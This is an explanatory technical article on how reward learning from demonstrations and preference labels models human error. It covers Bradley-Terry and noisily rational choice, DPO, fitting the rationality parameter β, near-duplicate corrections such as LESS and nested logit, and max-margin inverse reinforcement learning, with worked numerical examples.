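# Modelling human error in reward learning: noise, margins and systematic bias in demonstrations and preference labels

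## Learning a reward function from human choices

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers its goal from evidence people supply, instead of being given one written by an engineer. The evidence may be behaviour, such as a person driving a car, or judgment, such as a person saying which of two answers is better. Engineers turned to reward learning because many goals are hard to write as formulas. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the example of highway driving, which involves trading off following distance, speed, choice of lane and the safety of pedestrians. Though competent drivers, they did not believe they could say with confidence how much weight each factor should get. The best-known use of reward learning today is in chatbots. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental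 Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, called learning from human judgments the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models.

People make mistakes when they drive and when they judge. Learning their goals from their choices requires an account of how mistaken choices relate to what they want, and different accounts can lead to very different goals from the same data.

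### States, policies and returns

Reward learning takes its vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as the positions and speeds of the driver's car and those nearby. An action is what the driver does in that state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and following it produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions. A reward function assigns a number to behaviour, usually state by state, with higher numbers for what the person wants more.

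The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, where a reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, three successive rewards of 1 give a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. A γ below 1 also keeps the sum finite when a trajectory never ends, as Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*. The value of a policy is its average return, and an optimal policy is one with the highest value. For a chatbot, most of this reduces to a single step, in which the state is the user's prompt, the action is the whole response, and the return is the reward of that response.

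Much of the older work takes the reward to be a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of a state such as "in the middle lane" or "has just hit another car". Write φ(s) for the list of feature values in state s, and w for the list of weights. The reward is then w · φ(s): multiply each feature by its weight and add up. The feature expectations of a policy π are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy produces on average:

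μ(π) = E[ φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + … ]

The value of the policy is w · μ(π). Suppose the middle lane has a weight of 0.2 and a collision a weight of −0.8, and a policy averages 6 discounted steps in the middle lane and 0.5 discounted collisions. Its value is 0.2 × 6 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8. Two policies that steer differently but have the same feature expectations have the same value, whatever the weights.

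### Demonstrations

A demonstrator is a person whose own behaviour is the data. Behaviour cloning, the most direct use of this data, fits a policy to reproduce the demonstrator's action in each state. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function that explains the actions. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

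Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the difference between cloning a policy and learning a reward function with a robot that has to cross a city quickly. A cloned policy contains the turns the expert made, which is little help at an intersection the expert never visited. A reward function that favours high speed limits and penalises stop signs also applies to streets missing from the demonstrations. Most algorithms find such a function by adjusting its weights so that the demonstrated behaviour scores well against the alternatives found so far, computing the best policy for the new weights, and repeating both steps until the process converges.

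Demonstrations alone never single out one reward function. If every weight is zero, every policy is optimal, including the demonstrator's, and multiplying all the weights by ten doesn't change which policies are optimal. Abbeel and Ng avoided this problem by matching the demonstrator's feature expectations μ instead of trying to recover the true weights w. The value of a policy π differs from the demonstrator's by w · (μ(π) − μ(demonstrator)), which cannot exceed the size of w times the distance between the two sets of feature expectations. So if w has size at most 1 and the learned policy's feature expectations are within ε of the demonstrator's, its value is also within ε of the demonstrator's, even if the weights are unknown.

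They also relaxed the requirement of optimal behaviour, assuming only that the demonstrator is "trying (without necessarily succeeding)" to maximise the reward. But the guarantee compares the learned policy with the demonstrator, and a policy that matches the demonstrator's totals also reproduces the effect of the demonstrator's lapses on those totals. Doing reliably better than the demonstrator requires a further assumption about which parts of the behaviour were lapses.

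### Preference labels

Some behaviour is easier to judge than to perform. Few people could operate a robot with many joints and a non-human body, but people can watch it move and say whether it is doing well. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) based a training method on this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. The contractors, who could also call a tie or decline to compare, took three to five seconds on an average pair. Meanwhile, a neural network called the reward model learned to predict their answers, and a policy trained on the reward model's current scores. Each experiment with real feedback took between half an hour and five hours of human time, and the contractors judged less than 1% of what the system did.

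A person who makes such comparisons is a labeller, and each recorded judgment is a preference label. A label indicates only that the chosen response is better than the alternative shown, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and both may be wrong. Some projects ask labellers how strongly they prefer one response, on a scale of up to eight points, but train the reward model only on which response they chose.

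Fitting a reward model requires a human model, a rule that links rewards to choices. The usual rule for comparisons is the Bradley-Terry model. It sets the probability that a labeller prefers response y₁ to response y₂ at σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where x is the prompt, r is the reward function and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The probability is 0.5 when the two rewards are equal and nearly 1 when the reward for y₁ is much higher. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible under this rule.

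For language models, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe a standard procedure with three phases. Engineers first fine-tune a language model on good examples; the result serves as the reference policy, π₀. They draw pairs of responses from it, collect labels and fit the reward model. Then they use reinforcement learning to find a policy π that maximises

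E[ r(x, y) ] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for departing from the reference policy. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much the two policies' probabilities for the same responses differ, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is needed because the reward model has learned only from responses like those of the reference policy, and its scores become unreliable for responses that are very different. Without the penalty, the policy can also collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

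Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same target without a separate reward model. The derivation starts from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution, π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/λ) / Z(x), where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = λ log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + λ log Z(x)

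Z(x) is expensive to compute, but it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that depends on the policy alone:

L(π) = −E[ log σ( λ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − λ log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ) ]

Here x is a prompt, y⁺ is the response the labeller preferred and y⁻ is the one they rejected. π is the policy in training, π₀ is the fixed reference policy, λ is the penalty weight and σ is the logistic function. E is an average over all the labels. Rafailov and colleagues write β for λ, but in work on human models β usually stands for how reliably people choose. Lowering the loss makes preferred responses more probable and rejected ones less probable, relative to the reference policy.

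In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as the three-phase procedure on controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. DPO is simpler to run, but it still relies on a model of how people choose, because its loss assumes the Bradley-Terry model. Mistaken labels also affect the policy as directly as they do in the three-phase procedure.

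*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats both demonstrations and preference labels as choices from a set of options. A labeller chooses between the two options shown, while a demonstrator chooses from all the trajectories she could have produced. Researchers have to guess what is in that larger set and may get it wrong. The size of the set affects what can be learned from a choice. In the paper's toy example, a robot must reach a goal without dirtying a rug. Comparing two paths that both end at the goal gives information about the rug but not about the goal. A demonstration gives information about both, because the person could have gone somewhere else. On this view, an error in either kind of data is a choice of something other than the best option in the set.

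### Errors that average out and errors that do not

Casper and colleagues model a label as a function of the person, the example shown and random noise. The noise produces random error, which is independent from one choice to the next and so averages out over enough choices. Systematic error, or bias, is part of the function itself and recurs in the same direction each time. Casper and colleagues warn that different labellers' mistakes can be correlated, in which case hiring more labellers does not help.

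A small example shows why the distinction between random error and systematic bias matters. Of two answers to the same prompt, A is better than B by 1 unit of reward, but B is longer. Under the logistic rule, a 1-unit advantage wins 73% of comparisons. Some labellers have only random error. Others have the same random error but also unintentionally add 1.5 units to the longer answer, which puts B ahead by half a unit.

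| | Random error only | Random error plus 1.5 units for length |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that one label favours A | σ(1) = 0.73 | σ(1 − 1.5) = 0.38 |
| Expected labels for A out of 101 | 74 | 38 |
| Probability that a majority of 101 favours A | 0.9999996 | 0.006 |
| Reward gap, A minus B, that fits unlimited labels | 1 | −0.5 |

A single label from the first group is wrong 27% of the time, but the majority of 101 such labels is wrong only about 4 times in 10 million. In the second group, a single label is wrong 62% of the time, so collecting more labels makes the majority more likely to be wrong. With 101 labels, it is wrong 99.4% of the time.

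A reward model would learn the values in the last row of the table, and DPO reaches the same values. Its training step weights each label by the probability that the current policy's implied rewards assign to the opposite verdict. When the implied reward for A exceeds that for B by 1, a label for A has weight σ(−1) = 0.27 and a label for B has weight σ(1) = 0.73. Among labellers with random error only, 73% of labels favour A and 27% favour B, so the total weight on each side is equal and training stops there. Among the biased labellers, the totals are equal at a gap of −0.5.

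Policy training can then increase the error. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability and the penalty weight λ is 0.1, the exact solution above multiplies the odds of B against A by exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148. The labellers preferred B by only 62 to 38, but the trained policy gives B about 148 times as often as A.

A bias can distort the learned reward without changing which answer the majority prefers. If A is better by 2 units but labellers add 1.5 units to B for its length, they choose A with probability σ(0.5) = 0.62. The majority is right, but the reward model learns a gap of 0.5 instead of 2. The effect also depends on whether labellers share the bias. If A is better by 1 unit, and half the labellers add 1.5 units to B for its length while the other half subtract 1.5, A still wins 65% of the labels even though every labeller is consistently biased.

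Careless errors do less harm. Christiano and colleagues allowed for them by assuming that a labeller answers uniformly at random 10% of the time, reasoning that people make mistakes at some constant rate even when the better option is obvious. In the example, this moves 0.73 to 0.71 and 0.38 to 0.39. Such noise moves every probability towards one half but never past it, so it cannot reverse a majority, whether that majority is correct or biased.

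Calling B the wrong answer requires a standard other than the labels. Researchers call a choice suboptimal when it falls short under the reward the person would endorse, say after reading both answers with enough time and knowledge to judge them. Jeon and colleagues call this the intended reward. Rafailov and colleagues call it a latent reward and add that nobody has access to it. In the example, we know its value only because we assumed it. A researcher with a real dataset would see 38 labels for A and 63 for B, and would expect the same counts from labellers who had no bias about length and thought B was half a unit better.

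## The noisily rational model of human choice

The Bradley-Terry rule for preference labels is the two-option case of a more general human model. In the noisily rational model, which many papers call Boltzmann rationality, a person chooses option c from a set C with probability

P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′))

Here r(c) is the reward of option c, the sum runs over every option c′ in C, and β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 every option is equally likely. Suppose three options have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. With β = 1 the person chooses them with probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. With β = 3 the probability of choosing the best option rises to about 0.95. For two options, the probability of choosing c₁ reduces to σ(β(r(c₁) − r(c₂))), which is the Bradley-Terry model with an explicit β.

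Jeon and colleagues also apply the formula to less obvious kinds of evidence, such as a person switching off a robot when she could have let it carry on, or instructing it in words when she could have said something else. To learn from a choice, a system starts with a prior probability for each candidate reward function and multiplies it by the probability of that choice under the candidate. At very large β, a candidate remains only if the chosen option has at least as much reward under it as every alternative, so one mistake by the person is enough to rule out the true reward function.

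In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) argue that noisily rational models are too simple for human feedback, and that researchers use them mainly because they keep learning tractable. Principled arguments also support the exponential form, though each holds only under certain conditions.

### From Luce's axiom to the exponential

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed an axiom about choice: the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on what else is on offer. If a diner picks soup twice as often as salad when those are the only starters, the ratio stays at two to one on a longer menu. This property is independence of irrelevant alternatives. As Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) explain in *LESS is More*, it follows from Luce's axiom that each option has a positive desirability v, and that

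P(c) = v(c) / Σ v(c′)

The axiom leaves open how desirability depends on reward. Setting v(c) = exp(β r(c)) gives the noisily rational model, but v could be some other increasing function. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, sets out what it takes to exclude the others. Suppose the odds of one option over another depend only on the difference d between their rewards, through an increasing function ψ(d). The odds of a over c equal the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c. So ψ must satisfy

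ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁) ψ(d₂)

and the only increasing functions that do are exponentials, ψ(d) = exp(βd) with β above zero.

This argument applies only if people sometimes choose among three or more options. If they only ever choose between two, there is no chain of odds to keep consistent, and any rule that makes the better option more likely as the gap grows will work. Chatbot developers use the Bradley-Terry model for choices between two options, where it is therefore an extra assumption. The choice of curve affects the estimated reward gaps. Suppose labellers favour one answer 73% of the time in one pair and 99% of the time in another. Under the logistic curve, the second gap in reward is 4.6 times the first. Under the cumulative curve of the normal distribution, which is also S-shaped, it is 3.8 times the first.

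The formula can also be derived from errors of perception. Suppose a person perceives each option's reward with an independent error and takes whichever option looks best. Pitis reports John Yellott's 1977 theorem that, with three or more options, such choices satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives only if the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long right tail. The choice probabilities are then exactly those of the noisily rational model. On this account, β describes purely random error, because the person's misperception of one option does not depend on the option's properties or on her earlier mistakes.

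### A person who falls short by ε

Jeon and colleagues derive the formula from satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough, without assuming anything about odds or perception. Suppose the best option has reward r_max and the person's expected reward is r_max − ε. Many probability distributions P over the choices c give this expected reward. Jeon and colleagues pick the one with the greatest entropy, H(P) = −Σ P(c) log P(c), a measure of how evenly the probability is spread, because any other would add an assumption about which mistakes the person makes.

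The problem is to maximise H(P) under two constraints: the probabilities add up to 1, and Σ P(c) r(c) = r_max − ε. The standard method attaches a multiplier to each constraint, here ν for the first and β for the second, and sets the derivative with respect to each P(c) to zero:

−log P(c) − 1 + ν + β r(c) = 0

Rearranging gives P(c) = exp(ν − 1) · exp(β r(c)). The first factor is the same for every option and only makes the probabilities add up to 1, so this is the noisily rational model, with β set to the value that produces the shortfall ε.

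The derivative of the expected reward with respect to β is the variance of the reward across the person's choices, which is positive unless all options are equally good. So the expected reward rises with β, and β falls as the shortfall ε grows. As ε approaches zero, β goes to infinity. When ε equals the difference between the best reward and the unweighted average of all the rewards, β is zero. A larger ε requires a negative β, which describes a person who tends to choose the worse options.

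If answer A is better than answer B by 1 unit, the expected shortfall ε is the probability of choosing B, so β = log((1 − ε)/ε).

| Shortfall ε | β | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 0.99 |
| 0.10 | 2.2 | 0.90 |
| 0.27 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.62 | −0.5 | 0.38 |

The last row matches the length-biased labellers in the earlier example of two answers.

The derivation concerns what to assume about a person when only the average cost of her mistakes is available. It gives no evidence that people spread their mistakes in this way. If a researcher also knows how long the chosen answers are on average, that becomes a third constraint, and the same calculation gives

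P(c) ∝ exp(β r(c) + κ · length(c))

where κ is the multiplier for length. This is the rule that the length-biased labellers follow. The principle of maximum entropy is thus compatible with systematic bias, and it leads to the plain model only when nobody has put information about the bias in.

### The scale of the reward

In the noisily rational model, β and r appear only as a product, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. We cannot tell from choices alone whether a labeller is careful with mild preferences or careless with strong ones. Pitis concludes that a claim about the right β has no meaning until the scale of the reward is fixed. Engineers who leave β out of the formula when training a reward model are setting it to 1, and the scale of the learned reward then also reflects how reliable the labellers are.

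Policy training has a similar redundancy. The best policy under the Kullback-Leibler penalty multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r/λ), so doubling the learned rewards has the same effect as halving the penalty weight λ. Pitis notes that searching over the reward scale and λ separately is therefore wasted effort.

Once β is fixed, noisy choices show how much better one answer is than another. If labellers always chose the better answer, A would win every comparison with B whether it was better by 0.1 or by 10. With noise, the share of labels for A depends on the size of the gap. A share of 73% corresponds to a gap of 1/β, and 88% to a gap of 2/β.

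In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out what unlimited data of each kind would reveal about the reward, assuming that β is known. If noisily rational labellers compare stretches of behaviour of every length, including single steps and empty stretches, their choices determine the reward of every step that can occur. Comparisons with an empty stretch fix the zero point, because an empty stretch has a total reward of zero.

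If the same labellers see only complete trajectories that begin in a starting state, their comparisons leave some ambiguity in the reward function. Let Φ be any function that has the same value in all starting states. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from state s to state s′ changes every trajectory's return by the same constant, so the comparisons stay the same. The rewards of steps that can never be reached are also undetermined. This ambiguity doesn't change which policies are better in the environment that produced the data.

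Even error-free comparisons determine the reward function only up to a positive multiple, at best. In some environments they determine only the order of the single-step rewards and which of them are zero, which is not enough for decisions under uncertainty. Suppose three outcomes are worth 0, 1 and 10 to one person and 0, 9 and 10 to another. Both people rank the outcomes the same way, but an even gamble between the worst and best outcomes is worth 5 to each of them, so the first should prefer the gamble to the middle outcome and the second should not.

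Skalse and colleagues warn that their result for noisy comparisons relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. For example, if labellers follow the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1 but answer at random 10% of the time, a researcher who fits the plain model will estimate a true reward gap of 1 as 0.89 and a true gap of 5 as only 2.8. The estimate cannot exceed about 2.9, however large the true gap is.

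### Fitting β to the kind of feedback

A researcher who already knows the reward function behind a person's choices can identify β from those choices. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, used this to test whether measuring β is worthwhile compared with assuming β = 1. They expected the right value to vary with the kind of feedback, since steering a robot well can be much harder than saying which of two runs was better.

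Ghosal and colleagues simulated people moving around a 10-by-10 grid of squares in four colours. A reward function gave each colour a number, and the four numbers were scaled to a fixed overall size so that β could not be confused with the scale of the reward. In the calibration phase, each simulated person gave five pieces of feedback under each of four known reward functions, and the researchers chose the β that made this feedback most probable. They then used five new pieces of feedback to infer an unknown reward function. They scored the result by regret, which is 0 if the policy trained on the inferred reward is optimal and 1 if it is no better than acting at random.

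They compared three conditions: a default that assumed β = 1, a fitted condition that used the calibrated β, and an oracle that used the true model of the simulated person. When the simulated people were noisily rational, fitting β did about as well as the oracle. It did much better than the default for people whose choices were very noisy.

Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. If a person picks an option whose true reward is 1 unit below the best, the probability of that choice under the true reward function is at most exp(−β), which is 0.37 if the system assumes β = 1 but 0.007 if it assumes β = 5. A system that assumes a high β therefore treats a single mistake as strong evidence against the true reward function. Underestimating β hardly raised regret, although it made the inferred numbers for the colours less accurate. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise erring on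 the low side.

They also simulated people with systematic biases. Myopic people discounted later rewards too steeply. People with an extremal bias gave too much weight to the most intense moment of a trajectory. Optimists overestimated the probability of outcomes they would like, and pessimists underestimated it. Each simulated person valued the available actions in one of these distorted ways and then chose among them with β = 1. In these tests the oracle had a full model of the bias.

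For demonstrations, fitting β reduced regret under myopia and under the extremal bias, though often not to the level of the oracle. Ghosal and colleagues give exact figures for people with both biases at once:

| Condition | Regret |
|---|---|
| Default (β = 1) | 0.37 ± 0.12 |
| Fitted β | 0.11 ± 0.08 |
| Oracle | 0.05 ± 0.10 |

The error margins are wide because each average covers only ten reward functions and two random seeds. The improvement over the default is still notable, because these people's choices had β = 1 given their distorted values. The fitted β was therefore no longer a measure of noise, since it reflected part of the mismatch that the biases caused.

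Fitting β did not help when the human was optimistic, and regret grew with the strength of the bias. The best β varied widely between known reward functions, so a value from the calibration phase did not carry over to others. When the optimism was strongest, Ghosal and colleagues found no reward function in a large sample whose noisily rational policy came close to the optimist's behaviour. When the human was extremely myopic, the noisily rational model described the behaviour well, but almost equally well with every reward function, so the true one could not be identified from the data.

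The results also depended on the kind of feedback. False beliefs about what will happen next distort demonstrations, which require planning, but don't affect comparisons between two completed trajectories. For myopic people, fitting β helped substantially with comparisons when the bias was within a limited range, but made little difference with emergency stops, where the person chooses when to halt a robot.

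Noise also affects which type of feedback is more informative. At high β, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons, because each demonstration is a choice from a very large set. The reverse was true at low β, because a very noisy person who can choose anything will often choose something uninformative, whereas a researcher can pick two options that distinguish between the candidate reward functions.

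Ghosal and colleagues repeated the test with seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known reward functions. They deliberately made the demonstration controls slippery. Fitting β on four of the reward functions and testing on the fifth improved the results from demonstrations. It did not worsen the results from comparisons, where people made few mistakes. Fitting β helped most when the system could choose which kind of feedback to request. Seven people on one small grid are weak evidence, and the method works only where people can follow instructions to pursue a given reward function.

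### Why no β can reproduce some biases

No positive β can match the labels in the example of the two answers. Under the noisily rational model, labellers choose A, which has an advantage of 1 unit, with probability σ(β). This is above one half for every positive β, but the length-biased labellers choose A only 38% of the time. If a researcher fits β to pairs like this one and rules out negative values, the best fit is β = 0, which treats the labels as coin flips.

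Real calibration data would be more varied. Suppose the better answer is always better by 1 unit but is longer in half of the pairs. The labellers then choose the better answer 65% of the time overall, and the fitted β is 0.62.

| | Labels for the better answer | Prediction with β = 0.62 | Gap learned with β = 1 | Gap learned with β = 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer is shorter | 38% | 65% | −0.5 | −0.8 |
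| Better answer is longer | 92% | 65% | 2.5 | 4.0 |

The fitted model is right on average but wrong about both kinds of pair. It also does not repair the reward model. With unlimited labels, a reward model that can give any answer any reward will learn the gaps that reproduce the observed percentages, even though the true gap is 1 in both rows. Changing β scales all the learned gaps by the same factor, so it cannot correct a wrong sign. In this case it makes the error larger.

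Ghosal and colleagues found a benefit in a different setting. They had five pieces of feedback and a reward function with only four parameters, so β determined how much to trust each piece. Trusting a biased person's feedback less reduced the harm from that bias.

Letting β vary from one comparison to the next doesn't remove this limit, because any positive β gives the better answer a probability above one half of being chosen. A model without the limit must let something other than reward affect the choice, or describe the person's errors across a whole policy instead of one choice at a time.

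### Near-duplicate options

Independence of irrelevant alternatives fails when two options are nearly identical, even if the chooser is unbiased. Suppose a traveller is indifferent between driving and taking a red bus, and chooses each half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. The axiom requires the odds between driving and the red bus to stay even, and the two buses are equally attractive, so each option gets a probability of one third. But the traveller would presumably still drive half the time and divide the other half between the buses.

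Gerard Debreu raised this objection in 1960, in a review of Luce's book. Pitis gives a version for language models in which ten of eleven equally good responses are paraphrases of one another and the eleventh has a different meaning. The noisily rational model assigns each response a probability of 1/11, so the paraphrases together receive about 91% and the distinct response about 9%.

The mix of responses in the data can cause this problem for preference labels too, even though each label involves only two options. Pitis cites 2023 work by Xu and colleagues, who showed that a reward model trained under the Bradley-Terry assumption systematically misranks responses when one category has many near-duplicates among the candidates.

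Demonstrations are more exposed to this problem, because the alternatives are all the trajectories the person could have produced, and most of those have many near-copies. Bobu and colleagues describe the effect on learning. If a demonstration resembles many other possible trajectories, the sum in the denominator includes many options that are about as good. The demonstration then has a low probability even under the true reward function, and the system learns too little from it. A demonstration in a sparse region, such as a path through a narrow gap between two obstacles, has few similar alternatives, so the system learns too much from it.

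### LESS: dividing by the size of the crowd

Bobu and colleagues proposed a correction called LESS, short for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections". It divides each trajectory's weight by a measure of how many similar trajectories there are:

p(ξ) ∝ exp(β r(ξ)) / ∫ s(ξ, ξ′) dξ′

Here ξ is a trajectory, ξ′ ranges over all possible trajectories, and s(ξ, ξ′) is their similarity. The integral is large where trajectories are crowded together and small where they are sparse. If there are three identical routes on the right and one on the left, all equally good, each right route has weight 1/3 and the left route has weight 1. Scaling the weights to sum to 1 gives the left route a probability of one half, compared with one quarter under the noisily rational model.

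Similarity depends on features. Writing φ(ξ) for the list of a trajectory's feature values, Bobu and colleagues used the kernel

s(ξ, ξ′) = (1 / (h√(2π))) · exp( −‖φ(ξ) − φ(ξ′)‖² / (2h²) )

The bandwidth h sets how close two trajectories must be to count as similar. At a distance of h, similarity is 61% of its maximum, and at 3h it is about 1%. If h is very large, all trajectories are equally similar and the correction cancels out. If h is very small, only exact duplicates share weight. LESS therefore departs from the noisily rational model mainly at intermediate bandwidths.

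To choose h, Bobu and colleagues take a sample of trajectories and look for the value that maximises

Σ log( Σ s(ξ, ξ′) )

where the outer sum runs over ξ and the inner sum over ξ′. This is the likelihood of the sample under a smoothed estimate of its own density. In the published formula, the inner sum includes each trajectory's similarity to itself, which grows without limit as h shrinks to zero. A search over all positive values would therefore need to leave that term out, as is usual in density estimation.

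They tested how well LESS describes people in an online study of 80 participants, three of whom were excluded for failing an attention check. Participants saw a grid with an obstacle in the middle. One group saw a route to the left of the obstacle, an equally long route to the right, and a bad route through the obstacle that served as the attention check. In this group, 47.5% chose the left route. The other group, of 37 people, saw the same routes plus two more on the right, with the same length, colour and number of turns.

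The first group's choices give the relative appeal of left and right as odds of 0.475 to 0.525, or about 0.9. This is enough to predict the second group's choices without knowing anyone's reward function. With three routes on the right, the noisily rational model predicts a probability of 0.9/(0.9 + 3), or 0.23, for the left route. LESS predicts that it stays at 0.475.

| | Share choosing the left route |
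|---|---|
| Noisily rational model | 0.23 |
| LESS | 0.475 |
| Observed | 0.41 |

The observed share differed significantly from the noisily rational model's prediction (p < 0.05) but not from LESS's (p = 0.4). The second result only weakly supports LESS, because with 37 participants many other predictions near 0.41 would also have passed the test. Participants also preferred one of the three routes on the right, which neither model predicted. The evidence against independence of irrelevant alternatives is more direct. Under that axiom, the left route should have been slightly less popular than a typical route on the right, but it was about twice as popular.

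Whether LESS improves learning depends on how people choose. In simulations with 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each of the two models, inference was more accurate when it used the model that had generated the data. Bobu and colleagues then asked twelve people to guide a robot arm carrying a coffee mug, for instance to keep it away from a laptop. No computer can list all the arm's possible trajectories, so the system has to sample some, and the inferred reward can depend on the sample.

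For single demonstrations in the laptop task, LESS gave more consistent answers than the noisily rational model with samples of 10, 30 or 100 trajectories, but the difference disappeared with 300 or more. With all twelve demonstrations pooled, LESS was less consistent than the noisily rational model. Bobu and colleagues could measure only consistency in this experiment because the true reward function was unknown, and they left open whether the noisily rational model was also more accurate on the pooled data.

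LESS also needs the right features. If people see two routes as different because of something missing from φ, LESS wrongly treats them as near-copies. In one simulation, Bobu and colleagues hid two of the features that determined similarity, and LESS still did better than the noisily rational model. They cautioned that if a missing feature separated all the options, people's choices would look noisily rational.

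### Nested logit and the case for the exponential

Economists have an older remedy for near-duplicates. In the nested logit model, which Pitis credits to Daniel McFadden, the researcher first sorts the options into groups called nests. The person chooses a nest and then an option within it. Within nest k, choices follow the noisily rational model with a parameter β_k of their own. The probability of the nest is

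P(nest k) ∝ exp(μ · I_k), with I_k = (1/β_k) log Σ exp(β_k r(c))

where the sum runs over the options c in nest k. I_k measures the attraction of the nest as a whole, and μ sets how strongly the choice between nests responds to it. If μ equals every β_k, the two stages collapse into the ordinary noisily rational model. If μ is smaller, options in the same nest take probability mainly from one another.

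If the ten paraphrases form one nest and the distinct response forms another, the odds of the first nest against the second are 10 to the power μ/β_k. With μ/β_k = 1, the paraphrases receive 91% of the probability, as before. At 0.5 they receive 76%, and at 0.1 they receive 56%, close to the intuitive even split. Someone has to choose the nests beforehand, whereas LESS requires only a measure of distance. Pitis proposes grouping similar responses in this way when training chatbots on human feedback, and in 2026 knew of no work that had developed the idea.

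Pitis aims to establish when the exponential rule is justified. For the choice probabilities, two conditions are enough when there are three or more options: the odds between any two depend only on their difference in reward, and better options are more likely to be chosen. These conditions suit options that are truly distinct, and they let engineers add or remove options without changing the relative odds of the rest. A researcher can test the first condition by checking whether the odds between two options change when others are added or removed.

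The second part concerns tasks with several steps, where the value of an action depends on the choices that will follow it. Pitis adds a condition that links how often an agent chooses an option to how much value the agent would lose without it. Together with the other axioms, this fixes the value of facing a set of options at

V = (1/β) log Σ exp(β Q(c)) = Σ P(c) Q(c) + H(P)/β

where Q(c) is the value of taking option c and carrying on from there. The last term is a bonus for having a choice. At β = 1, a crossroads with ten equally good roads is worth 2.3 units more than a single road that is just as good. Pitis acknowledges that the added condition is a strong assumption, and that adopting it is a decision about whether the agent should value its own ability to choose.

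The same bonus appears in models of human demonstrators, including the one used by Ghosal and colleagues. A person in such a model would give up as much as 2.3 units of reward to reach the crossroads, even if the ten roads were nearly identical. Some methods avoid this by assuming that the demonstrator values each action as if she would act perfectly afterwards. Skalse and colleagues showed that unlimited demonstrations leave the same ambiguity about the reward function under either assumption, so long as the assumption is true. The axioms do not show which assumption better describes how people behave. Luce meant his axiom as a description of human choice, but Pitis uses the axioms only to prescribe how an artificial agent should choose.

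## Margins that tolerate imperfect choices

The noisily rational model gives every option some probability, so mistakes are unlikely but possible. Before that model became standard, researchers learned from demonstrations with a method that uses no probabilities. It searches for a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour exceeds the alternatives in value by a required amount, called a margin, and it penalises any shortfall.

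### The demand to beat every alternative

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell first characterised every reward function that makes a given policy optimal. If the reward depends only on the state, the policy is optimal when, in each state, its action gives an expected next-state value at least as high as any other action does. Lecture slides by Oh, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive this condition from the definition of an optimal action. A reward of zero in every state also satisfies the condition, so Ng and Russell looked for the reward function that gives the demonstrated actions the largest margin over the others. According to course slides from Brown University (2024), this requires a cap on the rewards, since multiplying them all by ten would otherwise widen every margin, and a penalty that favours rewards of zero in most states.

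Abbeel and Ng compared whole policies instead of single actions. In each round, their algorithm has a list of policies with feature expectations μ₁, μ₂ and so on, and it solves

maximise t, subject to w · μ(demonstrator) ≥ w · μⱼ + t for every j, and ‖w‖ ≤ 1

It then computes the best policy for the weights w, adds it to the list and repeats until t is close to zero. The number t is a margin that is the same for every alternative.

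This scheme fails when the demonstrator is inconsistent. Suppose a driver takes one route on half her trips and another on the rest. Her feature expectations are the average of the two routes', so for any weights her value is the average of their values, which cannot exceed both. Once both routes are on the list, the largest possible margin t is zero, and all-zero weights achieve it. Requiring a positive margin therefore leaves no solution, and accepting a margin of zero may produce a reward function that gives every route the same value.

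Abbeel and Ng could accept this because they did not need the final weights. Their algorithm returns all the policies it found, and either a designer picks an acceptable one or the algorithm mixes them to match the demonstrator's totals. But someone who wants a reward function to use in another city does not get a usable one.

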